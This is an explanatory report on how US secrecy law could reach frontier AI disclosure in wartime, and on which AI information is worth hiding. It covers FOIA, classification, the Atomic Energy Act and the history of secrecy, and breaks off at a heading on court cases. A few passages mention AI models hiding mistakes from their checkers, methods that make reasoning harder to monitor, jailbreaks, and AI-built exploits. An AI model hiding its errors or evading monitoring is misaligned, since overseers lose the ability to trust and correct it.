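# Wartime secrecy law and public transparency about frontier AI in the United States

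## What the public learns about frontier AI, and how information is made secret

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. In the United States, private companies build these models, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from documents that the companies choose or are required to publish. In a war, federal officials might want to keep some of those documents from an enemy, which would mean keeping them from the public too. Congress and successive presidents created the existing secrecy rules for nuclear weapons, patents, power grids and government files, and how far they apply to private AI companies is mostly untested. Some of these rules forbid a company to disclose information, while others only let an agency withhold its own copy and leave the company free to publish.

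### What companies and agencies publish

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. No American law requires anyone to publish them. Some developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish theirs anyway, and a secrecy rule can do very little after that because copies spread. The American companies with the strongest models keep their weights private, as much for commercial reasons as for security.

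Companies also choose how much to reveal about the data, algorithms and amount of computing used in training, and they used to reveal more. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, the hardware and the training method. European Union law now requires a public summary of the training data, but American law has no general equivalent.

Dangerous-capability tests measure, for example, whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. The public mostly learns the results from system cards, the reports developers publish with their models to describe each model's tests, abilities and known faults. Developers also publish safety frameworks, which explain how they test for severe risks and what they will do when they find them. Companies began publishing both documents voluntarily. Since January 2026, a California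 law has required the largest developers to publish a framework, and a report with each new frontier model.

Frontier developers must send California incident reports on the most serious failures, but the state keeps the individual reports confidential. The public's knowledge of a particular failure therefore still depends largely on whether the developer decides to describe it.

The last kind of information is the government's own test results, its correspondence with AI companies, and the rules officials apply to those companies. Until mid-2026 the main public source was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. It published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. In a June letter to two White House officials, Senator Ted Budd (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its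 findings, and asked the officials to let its research appear "to the extent possible". By November the unit had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described a recent request that its officials report informally to a White House office. Because CAISI had published voluntarily, no secrecy law was needed for it to stop.

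President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, a week before the first press report about CAISI. The order directs the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. A model that passes a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, as Budd pointed out. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). Participation is voluntary on paper because the order creates no mandatory licensing, as the House Republican Policy Committee's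 *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses. The White House finalized the detailed framework in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The public depends on companies choosing to disclose most of this information, though state and European laws require some disclosure. Government test results are the easiest part for officials to classify because of how classification works.

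### Classification under Executive Order 13526

Ordinary government secrecy rests on a presidential order whose terms Congress did not write. The current order is Executive Order 13526, President Obama's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). It was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification, described the system in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

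Officials classify information as Confidential if they could reasonably expect a leak to damage national security, Secret if they could expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they could expect exceptionally grave damage. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and others whom the President designates, and officials with a written delegation can make the initial decision to classify. They must generally also set a date or event for declassification, normally within 10 years and at most 25.

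An official with that power can classify information only if three further conditions hold. The information must fall into one of eight subject categories, and it must be "owned by, produced by or for", or under the control of, the United States government. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the official should leave the information unclassified.

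Information about frontier AI would easily fit the order's subject categories. One covers scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security, and another covers the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. The order bars officials from classifying basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security" and from using classification to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. An official could probably classify a test of a model's hacking ability under these rules.

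Most private AI research does not meet the condition that the government own or control the information. Suppose a company trains a model with its own money, tests whether the model can break into a power utility, and writes up the result. No federal official can classify that report. If NSA staff run the same test and write an identical report, they can classify theirs, but the company could still publish its own.

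Work that a company does for the government under contract counts as "produced for" the government, so officials can classify it even when it sits on the company's servers. Contractors, licensees and grantees who produce information they believe needs classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. The hardest case is a private report that a company has voluntarily given to an agency. In classification practice, "control" has meant the power of the agency where information originates to regulate access to it. An agency can regulate access to its own copy of the report, but receiving that copy gives it no power over the original. Officials who want that power have to get it another way, usually through a contract.

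Sanctions under the order, such as suspension, removal or loss of access, apply to federal employees and to the government's contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. Criminal liability comes from statutes, chiefly the Espionage Act of 1917, which covers certain disclosures of national defense information. Courts have generally read that phrase to mean information the government itself holds closely, so the Act does not readily cover research that a company did on its own.

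Two statutes do apply to private work. The Atomic Energy Act creates Restricted Data, a category of nuclear information that is secret from the moment it exists. Ordinary classification requires an official's decision and government ownership or control of the information. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes Restricted Data as unique in requiring neither. The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government issue secrecy orders on patent applications. Whether either statute could cover much of AI is a separate question.

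### The Freedom of Information Act

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, and it must release the parts it can reasonably separate from exempt material. A requester who gets a refusal can sue. The Act does not reach a company's own files, so a safety report becomes open to a FOIA request only once an agency has a copy. Four exemptions matter most for AI:

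- Exemption 1 covers records that officials have properly classified under an executive order. Judges can check whether the officials followed the order, though they usually defer to an agency's prediction of harm.
- Exemption 3 covers records that another statute shields. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists the statutes that courts have accepted, including provisions on Restricted Data, patent applications and export license applications.
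- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone outside it, such as a company's customer list.
- Exemption 5 covers internal government deliberations and legal advice, along with some communications with the President.

### Disclosure bans and disclosure exemptions

A disclosure ban is a law or order that forbids whoever holds the information from sharing it. A disclosure exemption lets the government refuse to release its own copy but leaves the company free to speak. The two apply to different people, and challenging each requires a different kind of case, though people often describe both as the government "making something secret".

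Suppose a developer applies for a patent on a new training method and receives a secrecy order. The order bans the developer from publishing the method or describing it at a conference, even though the developer's own engineers invented it and the developer funded the work. Such an order can raise the problem of prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before publication, which American courts presume unconstitutional.

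The White House's refusal to release its framework for testing AI models is a real example of a FOIA exemption in use. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, filed a FOIA request in August 2026 for the framework and the legal authority behind it, then sued four agencies on September 1, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director responded for all four. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld them all, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

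The government withheld the seven-page framework under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5, and a draft executive order under Exemption 5 alone. The other 28 records were messages to AI labs naming "trusted partners" who could use a covered model before release. The government withheld those under Exemptions 1, 3 and 4, saying the names came from confidential customer lists.

Some of these grounds look open to challenge. For Exemption 3, the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is not on the U.S. Department of Justice's July list of statutes that courts have accepted. Its absence does not show that the argument fails, but the government may be asking a court to accept it for the first time. For Exemption 1, the letter predicted "grave damage to national security", a phrase that does not exactly match any of the three classification levels. Bot Mutiny had found no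 court ruling on any of these grounds by early November.

Even if the government wins the right to withhold every page, its FOIA refusal does not require the labs that received those 28 messages to keep them secret. If a lab's employees cannot talk about the messages, some other obligation must prevent them, such as a nondisclosure agreement they signed to get classified information. A company lawyer who receives a government letter calling something "exempt" should ask for the document that creates that obligation before telling anyone to keep quiet.

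An exemption under the Freedom of Information Act normally allows an agency to withhold a record but does not require it to, as the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* in 1979. The agency can often release an exempt record if it wants to, unless classification or another law forbids it.

### What a war or national emergency changes

War by itself changes few of the rules for making information secret. Executive Order 13526 has the same classification levels, the same rules on who may classify and the same ownership condition in war as in peace. Its emergency clause loosens secrecy by allowing agency heads to share classified information with people who lack clearance when lives are at imminent risk or the homeland needs defending. FOIA's nine exemptions also stay the same. In practice, war would help officials argue convincingly that disclosure would damage national security,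 and judges would probably defer more.

Two legal rules change automatically when the country is at war. Secrecy orders on inventions, which otherwise need renewal every year, stay in force until a year after hostilities end. Anyone who publishes or passes on defense information intending it to reach the enemy can also face the Espionage Act's heaviest penalties, up to death. Congress last declared war in 1942, so a lawyer would first have to determine whether an undeclared conflict counts as war.

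Declaring a national emergency does not by itself give anyone the power to silence a company. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the President must name the particular statutes he intends to use. However, the Invention Secrecy Act, on its face, keeps secrecy orders in force during a declared emergency and for six months after it ends.

Further secrecy would require a new decision. The President could rewrite the classification order in a day, adding an AI category or allowing longer secrecy. He could also delete the ownership condition, but that would probably achieve little by itself, because the order governs the executive branch and the people who deal with it. A company that has signed no agreement with the government would still have no legal duty to obey. To bar private developers from publishing their own findings, the government would need an existing statute that covers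 them or a new one from Congress, and either could face a First Amendment challenge. In the Second World War, the power to censor messages leaving the country came from a statute that Congress passed eleven days after Pearl Harbor, for that war only, while the domestic press followed a voluntary code.

| Legal route | Type | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Classification under Executive Order 13526 | Ban | Officials, contractors and others with authorized access to government information |
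| Restricted Data (Atomic Energy Act) | Ban | Potentially anyone, including private researchers |
| Secrecy order (Invention Secrecy Act) | Ban | The inventor and others with notice of the order |
| Espionage Act | Ban, with criminal penalties | Potentially anyone, for national defense information |
| Contract or nondisclosure agreement | Ban, by consent | Whoever signed |
| Export controls | Ban on transfers abroad or to foreign nationals | Whoever holds the controlled technology |
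| FOIA Exemptions 1, 3, 4 and 5 | Exemption | Nobody; the agency may withhold its copy |
| Critical infrastructure information law of 2002 | Exemption | The government, for its copy; the company stays free to speak |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Exemption | The government, for its copy; the company stays free to speak |

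## Deciding what would be worth hiding in a war

Before officials choose a legal way to keep information secret, they have to decide which information is worth hiding. They need to weigh how much a piece of information would help an enemy against how much safety would suffer if outsiders at home could no longer see it. They need to count only the advantage that the enemy couldn't soon get some other way.

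### The case for secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early case for tighter security at American AI labs in his 2024 essay *Lock Down the Labs*, part of the series *Situational Awareness*. He thought the labs might, within three or four years, build AI that could match people at most mental work, and that China would try to steal it.

He wanted to protect two things. One was model weights. A finished model is a large file, so a thief who copies it gets the product of years of work and can ignore the developer's safeguards. He worried most about the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, because the thief could use it to catch up almost at once.

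The other was what he called algorithmic secrets, the technical ideas behind training. He guessed that a lead in these could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. By comparison, he thought export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs about threefold. He thought labs could keep these ideas secret, even though an employee could give away many of them in a short conversation. Perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough, and trading firms keep secrets that are just as easy to repeat.

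Aschenbrenner's historical example was graphite. In 1940 colleagues persuaded the physicist Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a chain reaction. A German physicist then got the same measurement wrong, with no published figure to check it against, and the German project turned to heavy water. Historians disagree about how much that error mattered.

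He also thought secrecy could make AI development safer, because American developers could slow down to fix problems if they had a lead of a year or two, but not a month or two. He conceded that stealing GPT-4's weights would have done little for China, and he did not ask labs to hide what they learned about their models' faults.

Later writers on security mostly kept this argument but added drawbacks. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* agrees that AI companies are far from being able to resist a determined state, but warns that reaching that level of security would greatly slow safety research, along with everything else.

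By 2026 the case had become government policy. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed in June, tells the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing companies protect their technology. The help includes threat intelligence, personnel vetting and better security at data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. These measures make theft harder without stopping companies from publishing.

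Officials also worry about copying that involves no theft of files. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six Chinese companies of doing this across millions of exchanges with American models, often through resellers that hide who is asking. The agencies believe distillation has greatly shortened those companies' development time. If they are right, a ban on publishing methods would not prevent this kind of copying as long as the models have customers.

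The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, worries about models that companies use internally before announcing them. According to the institute's *Under the Radar*, these models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. A foreign government that stole one could get better hacking and bioweapons capabilities than American defenders had. The institute therefore wants companies to tell the government more, since officials cannot prepare for capabilities they don't know about. A company might use the need to keep information from an enemy as an excuse to keep it from Washington too.

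Test results raise a narrower concern. If a developer reports that its model broke into a particular brand of industrial controller, an attacker with a similar model learns which controller to try. This is probably the best argument for hiding some safety information, and it applies far more to details like the brand than to general findings.

### The case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, used to think openness would make the AI race worse. He explained why he had changed his mind in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025. He expected that if a company developed very capable AI in secret, only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether it was safe. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously,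 and they would hesitate to bring in outside experts because any of them could leak. He guessed that publication would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem.

Kokotajlo's other objection is that the few people who controlled such a system in secret could use it against rivals at home. Even well-meaning leaders might be tempted to, for example to avoid blame for earlier reckless decisions. He also doubts that secrecy would work against its main target. The Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from most of Congress but not from Soviet spies.

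Under Kokotajlo's proposed compromise, the weights would stay secret, but the public would know what the newest systems can do. Outside scientists could study those systems and criticize the developer's safety case, its written argument that a model will not cause a catastrophe. Kokotajlo thinks these arguments would do little to help a competitor build faster.

Kokotajlo had proposed something similar with the policy analyst Dean Ball in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They wanted a company to disclose that its model had reached a major new capability without disclosing how. A federal institute could make the announcement without naming the company, and companies could redact the safety cases they publish. The two had disagreed about California's main AI safety bill that year, so their proposal did not depend on a shared view of regulation.

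*AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, from July 2026, recommends publishing far more: nearly all frontier research, including code and training methods, while guarding the weights and some of the data. It argues that bad regulation is a greater danger than secret foreign projects, and that regulators who can consult only the companies they regulate will get biased advice. The plan acknowledges that companies might avoid studying their models' misbehavior if they could not keep embarrassing results private.

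Outsiders have trouble publishing what they learn even without a secrecy law. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by someone who had spent months on a public review of AI risk, objects that independent evaluators must justify in advance each piece of information they want to release. A wartime ban would add to that requirement and leave evaluators less room to argue for release.

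Secrecy can also distort competition. In September 2026, more than two dozen organizations from left and right asked the White House to release its framework for reviewing frontier models (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Officials had previewed it to selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition argued that this favors the largest labs because everyone else has to build models without knowing the rules (reported in Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). An enemy would probably gain little from the procedural parts of such a document.

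Much of this dispute depends on how much a rival already knows. Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence will learn the important facts anyway, so secrecy mainly keeps Americans uninformed. Aschenbrenner agreed that the labs leaked badly in 2024, but he thought the government could help them stop. Neither has direct evidence about what China has obtained, and any such evidence is probably classified.

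War would affect the case for some of these proposals more than others. The *AI 2040* plan assumes that the United States and China have a deal and inspect each other's data centers, so its case for publishing training methods would be much weaker if the two countries were fighting. Kokotajlo's case for publishing safety arguments does not depend on such a deal, and it might be stronger in wartime, when the military would be rushing to use new models and mistakes would do more harm.

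### Weighing each kind of information

The case for secrecy is clearest for a model's weights. An enemy who obtained them would have a working model, while outsiders can learn most of what they need to know about its safety by using it through the developer's service. Scientists who study a model's internal workings do need access to the weights, but vetted researchers could do this work at the developer's site.

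A new law against publishing weights might still achieve little. Leading American developers already keep theirs private, so the main danger is theft, which calls for better security. A ban would mostly affect companies that want to publish. The leading American open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot had already released. By that measure, banning the publication of Ergo's weights would have denied China very little.

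It is harder to decide whether to hide training methods. A good method saves an enemy time and computing power, and it can help with every later model. But some methods also affect safety. For example, many current models write out their reasoning in words, which lets developers watch for bad intentions. A method that replaced those words with unreadable internal signals might improve performance but make the model harder to monitor. Outsiders should know if a company has adopted such a method, even if they are not told how to reproduce it.

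Methods are also hard to keep secret, because people can remember them. The *AI 2040* plan guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak if companies published almost everything, 47% if researchers worked behind a security barrier but could go home, and 14% if they could neither leave nor communicate with the outside. The plan says it was not written by security experts, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But a typical wartime publication ban would let employees go home at night, and on these guesses that would stop less than a third of the leakage expected under near-full openness.

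The general result of a dangerous-capability test should be treated separately from its details. Most readers, including legislators, need to know that a model can now help with serious cyberattacks, roughly how much it helps and how good the test was, but they don't need a list of the systems it broke into. In wartime, even the general result may be worth hiding, because knowing that something is possible makes it easier to copy. Quist, in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, counts the bombing of Hiroshima as the first declassification of atomic information, and Nagasaki as the second because it revealed that plutonium worked in a bomb. A government planning to surprise an enemy with a new AI capability would have a similar reason for secrecy, but only until it used the capability.

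Unlike model weights, findings about a model's misbehavior are usually not worth hiding. Suppose a developer discovers that its model sometimes hides mistakes from the people checking its work. An enemy could do little with that fact, but other American developers who train their models in similar ways could look for the same fault, and customers could stop using the model for work it might spoil. Enemy developers could also use the finding to make their own models more reliable. That could help their military, but it would also reduce the chance of an accident with an uncontrolled AI system, which might hurt both sides.

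Safety frameworks contain even less that an enemy could use, apart from details of how a company guards its weights. They are valuable mainly because they let outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has argued in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* that publishing frameworks and system cards gives policymakers evidence about whether further regulation is needed. Hiding these documents during a war would remove that evidence when Congress might be considering new powers.

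| Information | Part an enemy could use | Part that could stay public |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | All of them | What the model can do, its known faults, and access through the developer's service |
| Training methods | Instructions for reproducing the method | Whether the method makes the model harder to monitor |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Named weak systems, working attacks and detailed procedures | The kind of danger, its rough severity and the quality of the test |
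| Ways around safeguards | The exact technique, until there is a fix | That safeguards failed, how badly, and whether the developer has fixed them |
| Evidence of misbehavior | Inputs that reliably trigger it | Nearly everything else |
| Safety frameworks | Details of physical and computer security | Nearly everything else |
| Rules for government review | Classified test thresholds | Procedures, deadlines and companies' rights |

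### When a safety finding is also a recipe for attack

Some findings describe a weakness so precisely that a reader could exploit it. Software companies have long faced this problem with security patches, because anyone who compares the old code with the new can work out what flaw was fixed and attack people who have not updated.

Turning a patch into an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to run an attacker's code, used to require scarce expertise. Anthropic tested whether its Claude Mythos Preview model could do it by giving the model recent patches. The model built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and each attack gave a user with few privileges full control of the machine. It produced its first demonstration of a Windows flaw within 31 minutes, and the slowest full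 exploit took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

Attackers do not need the best model. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with public weights, could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack. The group's *Open-weight models* lists successful attacks on six Firefox releases.

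A report on an AI model can work the same way. If a system card gives the exact wording of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards, readers can use it until the developer finds a fix. The same is true of an input that makes a military model misidentify a target. In both cases, publishing the safety finding also reveals the attack, so even strong supporters of openness would probably accept a delay.

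It is often possible to disclose a failure in an AI model without revealing the technique that caused it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models after someone demonstrated a jailbreak. The America First Policy Institute could explain the episode, and why officials were worried, without saying how the jailbreak worked.

How long the technique should stay secret depends partly on whether an enemy is likely to find the same weakness and whether anyone knows how to fix it. Security researchers commonly give a software company up to 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. That custom partly assumes that nobody else knows about the flaw. The security expert Himanshu Anand thinks AI has made that assumption false, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. If an enemy's model is likely to find the same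 weakness, a long period of secrecy mostly keeps the victims from protecting themselves. This is a reason to quickly tell the people who can fix the problem and then publish, even in a war. Officials might reasonably hide the details for longer if nobody knows how to fix the weakness, which is more common with AI models than with ordinary software. Users would still need to know that the weakness exists so they can avoid relying on the model.

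### How long a secret would last

The value of hiding a training method depends heavily on how soon rivals would get it anyway, through their own research or a leak.

A simple calculation shows how these interact. Suppose rivals would rediscover the method in L months, and leaks occur at a steady rate of h per month. The chance that the secret has not leaked after t months is e^(−ht). Adding up this chance over time from 0 to L gives the expected number of months of protection:

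(1 − e^(−hL)) / h

Nobody has published a measured leak rate for an AI lab, so these numbers are only illustrative. With h = 0.1 (slightly less than a one-in-ten chance of a leak each month), the expected protection is about 2.6 months if L is 3 and about 7.0 months if L is 12. Even if rivals never rediscovered the method, the expected protection would be only 10 months.

The benefit of a secrecy law is only the protection it adds. Labs already keep many methods private for commercial reasons, so the law would help mainly by reducing leaks. If it halved the leak rate to 0.05, it would add about six days of protection for the method with L = 3 and about two months for the method with L = 12. For a method that the lab would otherwise have published, the law would provide the whole period of protection. Strict controls therefore make sense mainly for methods that rivals would take a long time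 to find.

The formula assumes that L is known, but it never is. If rediscovery could instead happen at any time, with a constant chance each month and an average wait of L months, the expected protection at h = 0.1 falls to about 2.3 months for L = 3 and 5.5 months for L = 12.

One way to estimate a realistic value for L is to look at the gap between open-weight models and the best private ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding when a publicly available private model first reached each major open model's score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights and 93 days behind a month later, on December 3, 2026. Other leading open models were between 71 and 175 days behind at release.

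Three months is only a rough estimate of L, and it could be too short or too long. It may be too short because the observed lag already includes the effects of leaks and distillation, while L is supposed to measure independent rediscovery. Putting that lag into the formula would count leaks twice. The causes are hard to separate in the case of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. NSA, CISA and FBI believe that Moonshot trained it partly on data extracted from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot credits its own work on the model's architecture, as 佘 reported in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), a Chinese commentary. Both the extracted data and the architecture work could have contributed.

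The measured lead may also be too short because, as Raschka points out, labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released. If the America First Policy Institute's two-month estimate still holds, a method behind a three-month public lead might have been unavailable to rivals for about five months.

Rivals may know a method long before they release a model that matches the one using it. They might lack the chips to train at the same scale, or they might have a better model that they have not released. A rival can also reach the same overall score with different techniques, in which case the original method is still secret but no longer worth much.

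The lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI estimated it at four months for general capability in May 2026 and six to seven months for cyber skills in October. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train for. For a method that mainly improves hacking ability, six months might be a better first guess than three.

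Officials have made estimates like this before. When the Manhattan Project prepared its first public account of the atomic bomb in 1945, one test for releasing a fact was whether a group of 15 competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. By that standard, a method that rivals would find in three months would not be worth hiding. Officials deciding what to hide about AI might want a shorter cutoff, because a few months matter more in a fast-moving field.

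After the war, a committee under the physicist Richard Tolman advised on releasing atomic information. Quist recounts that the committee thought there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but expected such control to weaken the country badly after perhaps twenty. In 1946, a group of senior reviewers went further and thought that hiding facts of nature for even a year or two would do harm. Both groups were advising in peacetime. Wartime officials would have good reason to give more weight to the next few months, but they would still need to estimate how many months secrecy could gain them.

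## Restricted Data: the Atomic Energy Act and AI

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 comes closer than any other existing law to letting officials stop a private company from publishing its own research. Its category of Restricted Data can include private work but covers only nuclear subjects. The Act may therefore apply to an AI model that can explain how to build a nuclear bomb. It does not apply to the methods for building AI models, and Congress would have to pass a new law to change that.

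### What counts as Restricted Data

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the Act (42 U.S.C. 2014(y)), Restricted Data means "all data concerning" any of three subjects:

- the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons"
- the production of special nuclear material, which chiefly means plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

"Design" includes blueprints, specifications, and the research behind them, even "theoretical analysis, exploration, or experimentation". A physicist's untested idea for a warhead could therefore qualify. The definition doesn't require the data to be correct or its author to have seen a government document.

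Information stays Restricted Data until the government removes it from the category. Sections 2161 (*Policy of Commission*) and 2162 of the U.S. Code require the government to keep reviewing Restricted Data and release whatever it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". Congress gave this job to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and the Energy Department now does it. If the data mainly concerns the military use of weapons, the Energy and Defense Departments decide together, and the President settles any disagreement.

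The two departments can also move military data into a category called Formerly Restricted Data. This information is still secret despite the name, and agencies protect it much as they protect other defense information. Congress amended the Act in 2013 to let the departments move weapon design information back into the Restricted Data category, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*.

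### Crimes and injunctions

The Act's main crimes involving Restricted Data are in two sections of the U.S. Code, *Communication of Restricted Data* and *Receipt of Restricted Data*. The penalty depends mostly on the offender's state of mind.

| Section | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a) | Anyone communicates, transmits or discloses it | Intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life in prison and $100,000 |
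| 2274(b) | Anyone communicates, transmits or discloses it | Reason to believe that it will be used in either way | 10 years and $50,000 |
| 2275 | Anyone acquires it | Intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life in prison and $100,000 |
| 2276 | Anyone takes, alters or destroys certain documents containing it | Intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life in prison and $20,000 |
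| 2277 | Officials, service members, contractors, licensees or their employees, past or present, disclose it to an unauthorized person | Knowledge or reason to believe that it is Restricted Data and that the recipient is unauthorized | $12,500 fine |

Section 2274(b) matters most for a publisher or an AI company because a prosecutor does not have to prove intent to harm. It applies if the speaker had reason to believe the data would injure the United States or give an advantage to "any foreign nation", which on its face includes allies.

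Section 2277 carries only a fine, but a person can violate it without having reason to expect harm. It applies to the employees of any federal contractor, and its text does not require the data to have come from the contract. An AI company that sells its models to a federal agency is a contractor, so an engineer there who knowingly published Restricted Data could violate this section.

Under section 2280 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, if the responsible agency judges that someone is about to violate the Act, the Attorney General can ask a court for an order to stop it. The Act can therefore be used for prior restraint. Both the crimes and the injunction power apply in peacetime as well as in war.

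### Where "born secret" came from

Senator Brien McMahon introduced the first draft of the original Atomic Energy Act in December 1945. It would have left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only "related technical information". According to Quist, the drafters could not work out how to separate the two. News of Soviet spying broke in early 1946, and the law that Congress passed that August restricted almost all information about atomic energy.

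Officials inferred the "born secret" doctrine from the structure of the Act, which never uses the phrase. Congress defined Restricted Data by subject and created a procedure for removing information from the category but none for adding it. Officials therefore concluded that any information that fits the definition is Restricted Data from the moment it exists.

It is less clear that Congress meant this to apply to private citizens' ideas. The AEC's official historian, Richard Hewlett, doubted that it did, and so does Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy. In 1946 the government's program held nearly all the important knowledge about the bomb, so legislators had little reason to think about private inventors.

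The law professor Mary Cheh analyzed the Act's text in a 1980 article, which Congress reprinted along with the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). She pointed out that the 1954 Act let the AEC issue rules to protect Restricted Data that people "received" in connection with an activity the Act authorized, and people do not "receive" their own ideas. The Act also gave the AEC "no power to control or restrict the dissemination of information" beyond what the Act or another law granted. The AEC had asked Congress to leave that sentence out because it might take away implied powers, but Congress kept it.

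Cheh accepted that the definition, read alone, is broad enough to include private work. But she thought courts should require a clear statement from Congress before they read a law to permit something constitutionally doubtful. She argued that even if the Act did apply to private work, the government could use only its criminal provisions and could not require independent researchers to get security clearances.

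The government's best reply is the statute's text. The definition covers "all data", and section 2274 applies to "whoever" has it, "lawfully or unlawfully". A court that gives more weight to a statute's words than to its history could easily accept this reading and still find that the First Amendment forbids some applications of the statute.

### How officials have applied it to private work

For decades officials usually got what they wanted by asking. In March 1950 the AEC asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies already printed, according to Quist. In the 1960s the AEC asked four companies to stop their private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, and all four did. They had AEC permits for the work, so they had good reason to cooperate.

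In 1998, the Energy Department formalized the process in regulations under which private work would count as Restricted Data only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy personally decided so in writing. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such information is secret from birth. Quist reads the Act as giving the government no power to put information into the category, only to recognize that it is there or to release it. Still, the rule helps a private researcher, who can ask to see the Secretary's decision. It offers less protection than a statute would because the department can rewrite its own regulations.

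The Secretary first used this power on June 26, 2001, for information about SILEX, short for Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had developed the process to enrich uranium for power plants. The process uses lasers tuned to affect only one form of uranium, which makes that form easier to separate. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs, and arms control experts worried that a laser plant would be smaller and easier to hide than a centrifuge plant. Work on the technology continued after it was classified, and in 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed an American plant to use it, though nobody built the plant.

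SILEX is the best evidence that the department will classify a private company's commercial research in peacetime, but it does little to show that the department could classify AI research. Uranium enrichment clearly falls within the second subject in the definition, so the Secretary did not have to interpret the law broadly. The decision also did not lead to a court ruling on whether Congress could make private ideas secret.

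### Near v. Minnesota and the Pentagon Papers

The only court fight over the doctrine began in 1979, and two earlier Supreme Court cases set the standard for it.

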